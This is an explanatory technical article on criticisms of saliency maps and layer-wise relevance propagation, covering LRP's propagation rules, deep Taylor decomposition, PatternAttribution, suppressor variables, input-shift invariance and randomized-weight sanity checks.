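# Criticisms of saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation, and the replies of the Berlin group

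## How LRP explains a prediction, and who is on each side

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that a neural network's prediction depends on. For a network that labels photographs, the map gives each pixel a score. Researchers usually display these scores as a heatmap, with red for pixels that count towards the label and blue for those that count against it. Such scores are called attributions, and they can also be assigned to other features, such as words in a sentence or genes in a tissue sample. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one method of computing attributions. Researchers in Berlin introduced it in 2015 and have since revised it. Critics have shown that several saliency methods, including some versions of LRP, fail tests that a faithful explanation should pass.

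Engineers use attributions to find out whether a model that predicts well does so for acceptable reasons. Samek, Arras and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a competition-winning classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. If the test photographs carry the same tag, engineers can't detect this problem from the test results, but they can from a heatmap with its hottest pixels on the tag.

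It is much harder to establish whether the heatmap itself is right, because nobody knows for certain what a trained network uses. If the map for a horse picture highlights the grass, the map may be wrong, or the network may really rely on grass. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, report that no empirical test they could think of separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tries to get around this by using synthetic scenes with questions about them. The designers therefore know which objects a correct answer depends on, though the network might still have reached its answer another way. Samek, Arras and colleagues concede that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation. Much of the argument over LRP has therefore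 been about indirect tests and which of them a good method must pass.

### Gradient-based attributions

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. For a linear model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, the gradient is wᵢ and is the same for every picture. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which in the linear model gives wᵢxᵢ, the term that the pixel adds to the sum.

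Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the input. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The resulting scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input. Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient passes back through rectified linear units (ReLUs), which most image networks contain. A ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Guided Backpropagation also sets negative values of the backward signal to zero at each ReLU.

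Sundararajan and colleagues motivate Integrated Gradients with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero and gives the only input no credit, whereas Integrated Gradients credits it with the full increase of 1 from x = 0.

### The propagation rules

LRP starts from the output score of the class in question, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It assigns that score to the class's output neuron as its relevance and gives all other output neurons a relevance of zero. It then works back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels.

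Suppose neuron j receives activations aᵢ from the layer below through weights wᵢⱼ and has a bias bⱼ, a constant added to the sum. The contribution of input i is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the total is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. In the basic form that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) gave in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, neuron j divides its relevance in proportion to the contributions, and each lower neuron adds up what reaches it from above:

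Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

In a network without biases, the relevance each neuron passes to its inputs sums to its own relevance, so the relevance of all pixels sums to the output score. The group calls this conservation. With biases, conservation holds only approximately, because the inputs of neuron j together receive Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) and the bias absorbs the rest.

Conservation is a weak constraint. Montavon, Bach and colleagues point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) that a map can satisfy it by spreading the score evenly over all pixels or by assigning the whole score to the first pixel. What an LRP explanation shows depends on the rule for dividing each neuron's relevance, and the group has proposed several such rules.

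An example with a single neuron shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the neuron has inputs 1 and 2, weights 2 and −0.5, and zero bias. The contributions are then 2 and −1, the activation is 1, and the neuron has relevance 1 to distribute among its inputs. In the table, a superscript plus or minus keeps only the positive or negative part of a number, and l and h are the lowest and highest values a pixel can take.

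| Rule | Share of neuron j's relevance that goes to input i | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | (2, −1) |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 1 | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) | (1, −0.5) |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 1 | aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺), divided by its sum over all inputs | (1.33, −0.33) |
| LRP-αβ, with α = 2, β = 1 | α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σzᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σzᵢⱼ⁻ | (2, −1) |
| z+ rule (α = 1, β = 0) | zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σzᵢⱼ⁺ | (1, 0) |
| zB rule, with l = −1, h = 3 | zᵢⱼ − l·wᵢⱼ⁺ − h·wᵢⱼ⁻, divided by its sum over all inputs | (0.89, 0.11) |

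The second input lowered the neuron's activation. LRP-0 counts it as evidence against, the z+ rule gives it no relevance, and the zB rule counts it slightly in favour, because a pixel at its maximum of 3 would have lowered the activation further. LRP-αβ agrees with LRP-0 here only because of the numbers in this example. In every row except LRP-ε, the relevance passed down sums to exactly 1, so conservation is no basis for choosing between those rules.

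LRP-0, listed as the z-rule in the taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 100 and −99.9 give shares of 1,000 and −999. LRP-ε adds ε to the denominator, which damps this instability but absorbs some relevance. LRP-γ favours positive contributions and approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately; the 2015 papers use α + β = 1 with a negative β, and later ones use α − β = 1. The zB rule is only for the first layer, where the inputs are pixels with known bounds.

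A user can apply different LRP rules to different layers of a network. Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend LRP-0 or LRP-ε for the layers near the output, LRP-γ or LRP-αβ for the convolutional layers below (which scan the image with small filters), and zB at the pixels. This composite rule has more settings to choose than the 2015 versions had, and a verdict on "LRP" means little unless we know which rule was used in each layer.

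### LRP-0 and the gradient

The group presented LRP as a method that does not use gradients. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, proved that the basic rule gives the same result as gradient × input in networks with piecewise linear activations, including ReLUs. In a two-layer example, i feeds j and j feeds the output k. The rule multiplies relevance by aⱼwⱼₖ/aₖ to pass it from k to j, and by aᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ to pass it from j to i. In the product of these factors, aⱼ cancels, and aₖ cancels because the output starts with relevance aₖ. Summing over the active neurons j gives aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼwⱼₖ, where the sum is the gradient of the output with respect to aᵢ. Inactive ReLUs pass nothing back under either method.

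The proof requires that ε shrink to zero and that the denominator zⱼ include the bias, because only then does zⱼ equal the activation aⱼ of an active neuron and cancel. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) generalized the result in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They showed that, for any activation function g, LRP-ε equals gradient × input with the slope g′(z) at each neuron replaced by the ratio g(z)/z. The ratio equals the slope for a ReLU, but it can become enormous for a sigmoid, which is not zero at z = 0, and Ancona and colleagues found that the resulting maps were not meaningful.

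Because LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks, it has the flat-gradient fault that Sundararajan and colleagues credited LRP with avoiding. In their one-variable example, the output bias absorbs all the relevance at x = 2. They also objected that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function with different weights. Gradient × input depends only on the function, so this objection does not apply to LRP-0 in ReLU networks, but it does apply to LRP rules that depart from the gradient. The Berlin group departs from it deliberately, because in deep networks the gradient fluctuates wildly between neighbouring inputs. Samek, Arras and colleagues advise reserving LRP-0 for simple functions such as the topmost layers.

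### Deep Taylor decomposition

The group itself describes the choice of rule in the first LRP paper as mainly heuristic. Montavon and colleagues published deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) the same year, and it was meant to justify that choice. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus, for each input, the slope times the distance moved. If the function is zero at the reference point, then called a root point, these products add up to the function's value, apart from an error due to curvature. Each product can serve as the attribution of one input.

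Expanding a whole network this way works badly because the nearest root may look identical to the original picture, in which case the difference between them doesn't explain the prediction. DTD instead expands each neuron separately. It models a neuron's relevance as its activation multiplied by a constant. An active ReLU is linear in its inputs, so the expansion of this model has no curvature error.

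In the one-neuron example the activation is 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, and it vanishes everywhere on the line x₂ = 4x₁. Each point on that line yields a different explanation of the same input (1, 2):

- The origin lies at distance (1, 2), and multiplying by the weights gives (2, −1), the result of LRP-0.
- The point (0.5, 2) changes only the input with a positive weight. It gives (1, 0), the z+ rule.
- The point (0.33, 1.33) gives (1.33, −0.33), LRP-γ with γ = 1.
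- The nearest root, about (0.53, 2.12), gives (0.94, 0.06). Montavon and colleagues call this the w² rule, because it divides relevance by squared weights, and intend it for inputs without bounds.

The range of values the inputs can take limits the choice. Activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, so the search that leads to the z+ rule stays within non-negative values. The zB rule comes from the same kind of search within the permitted range of pixel values.

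Montavon and colleagues require that biases be zero or negative, which guarantees that a root exists. Ordinary trained networks break this condition, so to apply DTD to two large image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, they treated positive biases as additional neurons that take a share of the relevance. They used the zB rule in the first layer and the z+ rule in all others. They also tested DTD on pairs of handwritten digits, where a small network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The maps put most relevance on the right digit. The pixel scores were also positive and added up to the output, but the rules guarantee both properties, so this result confirms the algebra and is little evidence that the maps are faithful. DTD gives users grounds for preferring one rule to another, but it replaces the free choice of a rule with a free choice of root point,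 and later critics disputed its assumption that the factor multiplying the activation is constant.

### The patch perturbation test

For evidence of faithfulness, the group relies mainly on a test that Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. The experimenter ranks 9 × 9 pixel patches of the image by their relevance in the heatmap, replaces the top patch with random values, runs the network again, and continues down the ranking. If the heatmap marks what the network depends on, the class score should fall fast. The test measures the drop, f(original) − f(image after k replacements), averaged over all steps k and all test images.

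LRP did better than gradient maps and deconvolution, an older method that also sends a signal backwards through the network, in a comparison on three large photo collections (SUN397, ILSVRC2012 and MIT Places). The comparison left out gradient × input, the method LRP most resembles, so it did not measure what LRP adds to that method.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score may fall simply because a photograph with scrambled patches is unlike anything in the training data. The group has since also run the test with inpainting, which fills each gap from its surroundings. This makes the images more natural, but the test still depends only on how the patches are ranked. Every rule in the table above ranks the first input over the second, so the test would give them all the same score on that neuron, even though they disagree about whether the second input counts for or against.

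### The Berlin group and its critics

Five researchers wrote the perturbation paper, and they form the core of the group. In 2015 Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon worked at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Bach at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), an applied research institute in the same city, and Alexander Binder in Singapore and at TU Berlin. Bach later took the name Lapuschkin, and Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* page lists the journal version of the paper under that name. A federal grant to the Berlin Big Data Center supported both the perturbation paper and DTD. The centre later merged into BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, which is based at TU Berlin and co-directed by Müller. HHI remains a separate institution, and members of the group work across both.

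The critics and this group overlap. Pieter-Jan Kindermans of Google led two of the critical papers. Müller co-wrote the first, on PatternNet, in which they argue that attribution methods confuse the signal in an input with the distractor that a model must cancel out. Three TU Berlin researchers, Maximilian Alber, Kristof Schütt and Sven Dähne, co-wrote the second, on shifted inputs. Julius Adebayo also co-wrote the second paper and later led the work on networks with randomized weights. Leon Sixt and colleagues at the Freie Universität Berlin made the criticism aimed most directly at LRP's own rules.

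## A linear model and a shifted input: the two papers by Kindermans and colleagues

Pieter-Jan Kindermans and his co-authors published two criticisms of attribution methods in 2017, each based on a test that is simple enough to work out by hand and that LRP-0 fails. One test uses a linear model that has to subtract noise from its input. The other changes the pixel encoding in a way that leaves every prediction unchanged but alters many of the heatmaps.

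### Signal and distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, start from the demand that an explanation method should at least work for a linear model, the simplest neural network there is. Their toy data have two inputs:

x = a_s · y + a_d · ε, with a_s = (1, 0) and a_d = (1, 1)

y is the quantity to predict and ε is random noise. The first term is the signal, the part of the input that varies with y. The second term is the distractor, which carries no information about y but obscures it. The first input contains both y and ε, and the second input contains only ε. Subtracting the second input from the first recovers y exactly, so a trained model has the weights w = (1, −1).

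Suppose y = 0.5 and ε = 2. The input is then (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5. LRP-0 multiplies each input by its weight and returns (2.5, −2), so the input that contains only noise gets relevance nearly as large in magnitude as the informative one. Kindermans and colleagues hold that the weights should multiply only the signal, (0.5, 0), which gives an attribution of (0.5, 0). The w² rule instead returns (0.25, 0.25). The z+ rule returns (0.5, 0), but only because the second weight is negative. If the noise entered the two inputs with opposite signs, the weights would be (1, 1), and for an input of (0.3, 0.2) the z+ rule would return (0.3, 0.2) instead of (0.5, 0).

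The weights of such a model mostly reflect the distractor. They must meet two conditions: w · a_d = 0, so that the noise cancels, and w · a_s = 1, so that y has the right size. With two inputs, the first condition fixes the direction of w and the second only its sign and length. If the noise were twice as strong in the second input, the weights would become (1, −0.5) although the signal had not changed. If the signal were twice as strong, they would become (0.5, −0.5), which point in the same direction as before. The weights alone therefore don't show where the signal is.

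The criticism does not apply when the noise is independent and equally strong in every input, because no choice of weights can cancel such noise and the best weights point in the direction of the signal. How much the criticism matters for image networks depends on whether their neurons receive structured distractors or this kind of noise.

### Learning the signal from data

Kindermans and colleagues propose to estimate the signal from training data. They split the input of a neuron into an estimated signal S(x) and a remainder. If the estimate is good, no linear function of the remainder can predict the neuron's output, which requires that cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y], with y now standing for the output w · x. If the signal is proportional to the output, S(x) = a · y, it follows that

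a = cov[x, y] / var(y)

They call the vector *a* the "pattern". In the toy data the second input has no covariance with the output, so *a* = (1, 0), as it should be. Stefan Haufe and colleagues had used the same formula for brain recordings in a 2014 paper, and Sven Dähne co-wrote both papers.

ReLUs complicate matters. Because a ReLU blocks negative outputs, a neuron's weights need to cancel the distractor only for inputs that activate it. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern for positive outputs and another for negative ones. The positive one is

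a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] · E[y]) / (w · E₊[xy] − w · E₊[x] · E[y])

where E₊ is the average over inputs with a positive output. PatternNet runs the usual backward pass for the gradient with these patterns in place of the weights, and produces an image of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution puts the product of weight and pattern in place of each weight, and produces a heatmap.

PatternAttribution is also a form of deep Taylor decomposition. Its root point is x − a · y, which in the example is (2, 2), the distractor, whereas LRP-0 uses the origin. Choosing a root point thus amounts to guessing which part of the input is noise. An earlier paper by Kindermans, Schütt, Müller and Dähne, *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016), matched several propagation rules to the assumptions about noise that would justify them.

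### The tests on VGG-16

To test whether any of this carries over to deep networks, Kindermans and colleagues used VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three dense layers (in which each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer below). They fitted the patterns on half of the training photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and reported results on its 50,000 validation photographs.

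Their first test scores a signal estimate as 1 minus the highest correlation between the neuron's output and any linear function of the remainder. Random directions scored close to zero. The weight vectors scored somewhat higher in the first layer but barely higher than random directions in the later ones. The patterns scored far higher in every layer. The linear and two-component versions scored about the same in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component version scored highest in the dense layers.

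The patterns score high, as expected, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by optimizing this measure. The weights' low score is better evidence. Weights that pointed along the signal would have scored well, so the low score suggests that neurons in VGG-16 receive structured distractors. But the measure cannot assess LRP-0, which in effect treats the whole input as signal and leaves no remainder to correlate with anything. Kindermans and colleagues still count the result against LRP.

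In the second test, patch perturbation, they replaced each patch with its mean colour and recorded the probability of the originally predicted class over 100 steps, which cover about a sixth of the image. Replacing patches in random order reduced the probability most slowly. The linear pattern estimator came next, followed by the w² rule and then LRP-0, which was only slightly better. PatternAttribution with two components reduced the probability fastest, by a large margin.

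The linear estimator solves the toy problem exactly, but on a real network it did worse than LRP-0, which gets the toy problem wrong. This weakens the paper's opening demand that a method give correct answers for linear models. Meeting that demand may be necessary, but it is clearly not sufficient. The comparison also left out the z+ and zB rules, which Montavon and colleagues had used for large image classifiers, so it shows only that PatternAttribution beat the most basic form of LRP.

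### Explaining the model or the data

The obvious objection to the toy example is that the model does use the second input. If a faulty sensor set that input to zero, the output would jump from 0.5 to 2.5. LRP-0 assigns the input −2, which is exactly its contribution to the output. An engineer who wants to know what the prediction depends on needs this information, which PatternAttribution does not provide.

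PatternAttribution also depends on the training data, not only on the model. Another model could have the same weights (1, −1) but be trained on two inputs that were independent and varied equally. Each input would then account for half of the variation in the output, the pattern would be (0.5, −0.5), and the attribution for the same input (2.5, 2) would be (0.25, 0.25) instead of (0.5, 0). The two models compute the same function but receive different explanations. This is a fault if the explanation is meant to describe the function, but desirable if it is meant to describe where the predicted quantity shows up in the data.

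*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial by the LRP developers Montavon, Samek and Müller, defines a feature as relevant if it is present in the input and the model reacts to it. The second input of the toy model meets both conditions, so it counts as relevant under this definition.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws the same distinction for Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. One version ignores correlations between features and the other accounts for them. The paper concludes that the right choice depends on the application, but it prefers fidelity to the model for most purposes. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this preference separates the model from the population people apply it to.

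### Suppressor variables

Haufe's group has developed the case for the data furthest. The second input in the toy data is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, one that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. Such variables are common in medicine. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, yet including age may still improve a model's predictions, because normal blood pressure rises with age. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age.

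In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) therefore propose that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. Müller is a co-author of this paper too. The team generated 100 data sets of 8 × 8 pixel images at each of five signal strengths, with the signal in two patches on the left and a distractor in the upper left and upper right corners. They trained linear classifiers and compared the heatmaps with the known location of the signal. DTD and both versions of LRP tested (LRP-0 and LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1) marked the upper right corner, which contains no information about the class. PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored almost perfectly at the highest signal strength.

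In the benchmark, the winning methods' maps for single images also had a weakness: they looked like the average map for the whole data set and hardly resembled the image itself. This has to happen for a linear model, because PatternAttribution returns the fixed vector of weights times patterns, scaled by the output, so every image gets the same map at a different brightness. In the toy example the result is always (y, 0), whatever the noise. This correctly locates the signal in the data but explains little about an individual prediction.

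Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived algebraically the scores that many attribution methods give to two inputs with correlated noise. Most methods give the suppressor a nonzero score, but PatternAttribution gives it zero. Wilming and colleagues also analysed pixel flipping, the family of tests that includes the patch perturbation test. Removing the suppressor makes predictions worse whenever the noise is correlated, so heatmaps that mark the suppressor do better on the test. This weakens the Berlin group's main evidence for LRP as a way to explain the data, though not as a way to explain the model. It equally weakens the evidence from PatternAttribution's win on VGG-16, which cannot have come from ignoring suppressors if marking them improves the test result.

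In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues list LRP and DTD among the methods that credit suppressors, and question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the toy data, if the noise ε rises from 2 to 3, the inputs rise to (3.5, 3) but the output stays at 0.5, so in this sense the noise does not affect the output. But if only the second input rises from 2 to 3, the output falls to −0.5. LRP-0 describes how the model responds to changes in single inputs, while PatternAttribution describes how it behaves on data that keep their usual correlations. Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different explanations. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know which ones affect the output. A regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on sex needs to know whether the model exploits sex or corrects for it, and LRP alone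 cannot show this.

The patterns have so far transferred poorly to harder problems. In *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a later benchmark from the same group with non-linear tasks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution again did well on linear data but badly in most non-linear cases, especially when the shape to be recognized could move around the image. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose PatternLocal as a replacement in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It fits a linear approximation to the model around one input, then computes a pattern from training data near that input. In their example, the inputs are (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d), the label is the sign of s₁ · s₂, and d is noise. The gradient generally attributes importance to the third input, a pure suppressor, while PatternLocal gives it zero.

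This example also shows a limit of the group's criterion, which counts a feature as important only if it is dependent on the target. The label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so each of the three inputs taken alone is independent of the label. None of them therefore counts as important, although the first two together carry the signal. Wilming and colleagues had acknowledged in 2021 that non-linear problems need a better definition. Gjølbye and colleagues compute the pattern from the model's approximate output rather than the true labels, because otherwise they would be explaining the task instead of the model. Both sides thus want fidelity to the model, but they disagree about whether to judge it on realistic or arbitrary inputs.

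Two of LRP's developers, Samek and Lapuschkin, worked with Pahde, Dreyer and others on *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), which applies the argument to concept activation vectors. These are directions in a network's internal activations that stand for a concept, such as a band-aid in photographs of skin. Researchers usually take the weights of a linear classifier that separates images with the concept from images without it. Pahde and colleagues show that distractors pull these weights away from the concept, and they use a covariance pattern instead. In three data sets with known concepts, the patterns matched the true direction better in every convolutional layer of VGG-16, while the weights separated the images better. Pahde and colleagues thus accept the analysis of Kindermans and colleagues for locating a concept, but this does not commit Samek and Lapuschkin to the view that LRP should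 ignore inputs that the model uses to cancel noise.

### A shift that the bias hides

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turn from the data to their encoding. Suppose that a neuron in the first layer computes w · x + b. Add a constant vector m to every input, and change the bias to b − w · m. The neuron now computes

w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

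All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the predictions and gradients are identical. Kindermans and colleagues propose an axiom they call input invariance, under which a shift that does not affect the model should not affect the attribution either.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a network of three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. The first network received pixel values from 0 to 1. The second had adjusted biases and received the same images with pixel values shifted to the range −1 to 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet gave the same maps for both networks, because none of them multiplies by the input.

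Shifting the input changed the explanations from gradient × input. With values from 0 to 1, the black background is zero and gets no relevance. After the shift, the white strokes are zero, and the background gets the relevance instead. The results for Integrated Gradients and DTD depended on the reference point.

Kindermans and colleagues then tried shifts that differ from pixel to pixel. One was a checkerboard. For another they drew a cat and solved for the shift that would make gradient × input show the cat as the explanation of one particular digit:

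m = (desired map) / (gradient) − x

They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. The predictions were unaffected, as the algebra guarantees.

| Method and reference point | Shift of −1 | Checkerboard | Hidden cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | same | changed | changed |
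| DTD with the origin as root point (LRP-0) | changed | changed | changed |
| DTD with the PatternAttribution root point | same | same | same |

The black baseline passes the first shift because Kindermans and colleagues set it to the lowest pixel value in the data, which falls by 1 with all the other values. It fails when the shift is a checkerboard, because a uniform image can't match a shift that varies between pixels. PatternAttribution, which later failed a test with randomized weights, passes here by construction, since adding a constant does not change a covariance. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an input, got the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

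### Whether zero should matter

The experiments are sound, but the axiom is open to dispute. LRP-0 and gradient × input measure each pixel's contribution relative to zero, which means black in the first encoding and white in the second. On this view, the maps differ because one compares each pixel with a black one and the other with a white one, and there is no reason why the two comparisons should give the same result.

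One argument for the axiom is that the person reading the heatmap sees the same digit and the same prediction in both cases. An engineer chose the encoding, and the reader may know nothing about it. Nothing in a heatmap from LRP-0 or gradient × input indicates that it is relative to zero. The hidden cat shows how someone who controls the preprocessing and the biases could exploit this. A reader would notice a cat on a handwritten digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar manipulation of a model for audio or text could go undetected.

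A reasonable requirement between the two positions is that the reference point must keep its meaning when the encoding changes. Integrated Gradients meets it if the user also adds m to the baseline, because the difference between input and baseline is then unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues note that suitable normalization before attribution would have kept many of the methods from failing the test, although they don't regard case-by-case repairs as a solution. Passing the test also proves little, because a method that returned the same picture for every input would satisfy the axiom.

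### The zB rule under a shift

The test covered DTD with only two root points, the origin and that of PatternAttribution. It left out the zB rule, which Montavon, Samek and Müller recommended as the default for pixel inputs in their tutorial, months before the second paper appeared. That rule passes. Splitting each weight into its positive and negative part, we can write the numerator of pixel i's share as

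xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻ = (xᵢ − lᵢ) · wᵢⱼ⁺ + (xᵢ − hᵢ) · wᵢⱼ⁻

The numerator contains the pixel value and its two bounds only as the distances between them. Shifting the encoding by mᵢ also shifts the lowest and highest possible values by mᵢ, so both distances stay the same. The denominator is the sum of these numerators, so it doesn't change either. The relevance arriving from the layers above is also unchanged, because those layers have the same activations and weights. The pixel scores are therefore the same for any shift, including the checkerboard and the cat, provided that each pixel has its own bounds.

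The one-neuron example from the previous section confirms this. With inputs (1, 2), weights (2, −0.5) and bounds of −1 and 3, the numerators are 4 and 0.5, which gives shares of 0.89 and 0.11. A shift of −1 changes the inputs to (0, 1), the bounds to −2 and 2, and the bias to 1.5, but the numerators are still 4 and 0.5. The LRP-0 relevances, by contrast, change from (2, −1) to (0, −0.5), and the bias receives the rest.

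This follows from the formula. In their digit experiment, Montavon and colleagues used pixel values from −0.5 to 1.5 and entered these numbers as the bounds, so the rule already took the encoding into account. Their derivation assumes that biases are not positive and that the bounds enclose zero. A shift can break both conditions, but this does no harm, because the root point moves with the image and so still exists.

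The protection depends on correct bounds. If the user shifts the inputs in the example but keeps the old bounds of −1 and 3, the shares become 0.67 and 0.33. Someone who deliberately hid a cat image in the preprocessing would presumably not disclose the new bounds for each pixel. The w² rule doesn't need bounds. It uses only the weights, so it is invariant under every shift. The z+ rule multiplies by the input, so it would fail if applied directly to the pixels.

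Neither invariant rule resolves the first criticism. In the toy model, the w² rule gives half of the relevance to the input that contains only noise. The zB rule, with any finite bounds on the data, also gives that input a positive share unless its value is at the upper bound.

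## Randomized networks: "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" and the 2023 reply

The input shift changed the heatmaps without changing any prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and tested whether its heatmaps changed. If a method produces the same heatmap for the trained and randomized networks, that heatmap can't help an engineer find out what the trained network has learned.

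Adebayo and colleagues were thinking of edge detectors, simple filters that mark sharp changes in brightness without using a network. But edges often coincide with the object in the picture, so an edge detector's output can look like a convincing explanation.

### Random weights and random labels

In the weight test, the experimenter replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers and computes the heatmap again, then does the same for each layer below it until no learned weights remain. Another version randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others. In the label test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The new network can only memorize these labels, so a method that shows what a network has learned should produce different maps for it than for a network trained on the true labels.

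Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, randomizing one block at each of 17 steps. They ran both tests on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The networks trained on shuffled labels reached over 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

They compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, and computed it with and without the signs of the scores. For ImageNet they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window and is near 1 if they are almost identical. To check the scale, they compared gradient maps with pure noise and got an SSIM of about 0.0003.

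The gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adds them up. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the object's outline after many blocks had been randomized, and SSIM and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once.

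The result is mixed because both methods multiply by the pixel values. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers, the product still looked like the image.

They also worked out why an untrained network can act as an edge detector. Take a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w, a ReLU at each position, and an output that adds up all the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

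Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ

where a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if not. In a uniform area all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge some are active and others aren't, so the gradient differs from its surroundings. This happens for almost any filter, trained or not.

LRP was only a small part of these experiments. Adebayo and colleagues mentioned LRP-ε as a method that approximates gradient × input, and included it in the weight test on MNIST in an appendix. They left out the z+ rule and the other rules that depart from the gradient, so the results provide little evidence about LRP as the Berlin group uses it.

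Because of a bug, the original paper described Guided Backpropagation as completely invariant to the weights. In the version corrected in 2020, randomizing the lower layers distorts the method's maps, though even the map of a fully random network closely resembles the input image. The finding that randomizing the upper layers makes no difference still stands.

### Signs and tasks

Some objections are older than the paper. Four of its authors had published a first version as a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to the workshop paper in *A Note about*, defending Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to develop. With a black baseline, the method gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and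 two maps that share so many zeros but are otherwise unrelated have an unsigned rank correlation of about 0.98.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. They got a similar correlation, 0.42, between two maps made by multiplying the digit by random numbers. When they kept the signs in the maps, the correlation fell to zero. The explanations therefore do differ between the networks, but a reader who sees only the brightness of the pixels may not notice. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that visualization needs more work, and did not claim to have shown that the maps are trustworthy.

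In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of multiplying by the input. On Inception, removing this factor from Integrated Gradients cut the SSIM after randomization by about half. In a text classifier, where similarity fell to about zero either way, the factor made little difference because a word's score is a sum over many coordinates in which positive and negative terms cancel.

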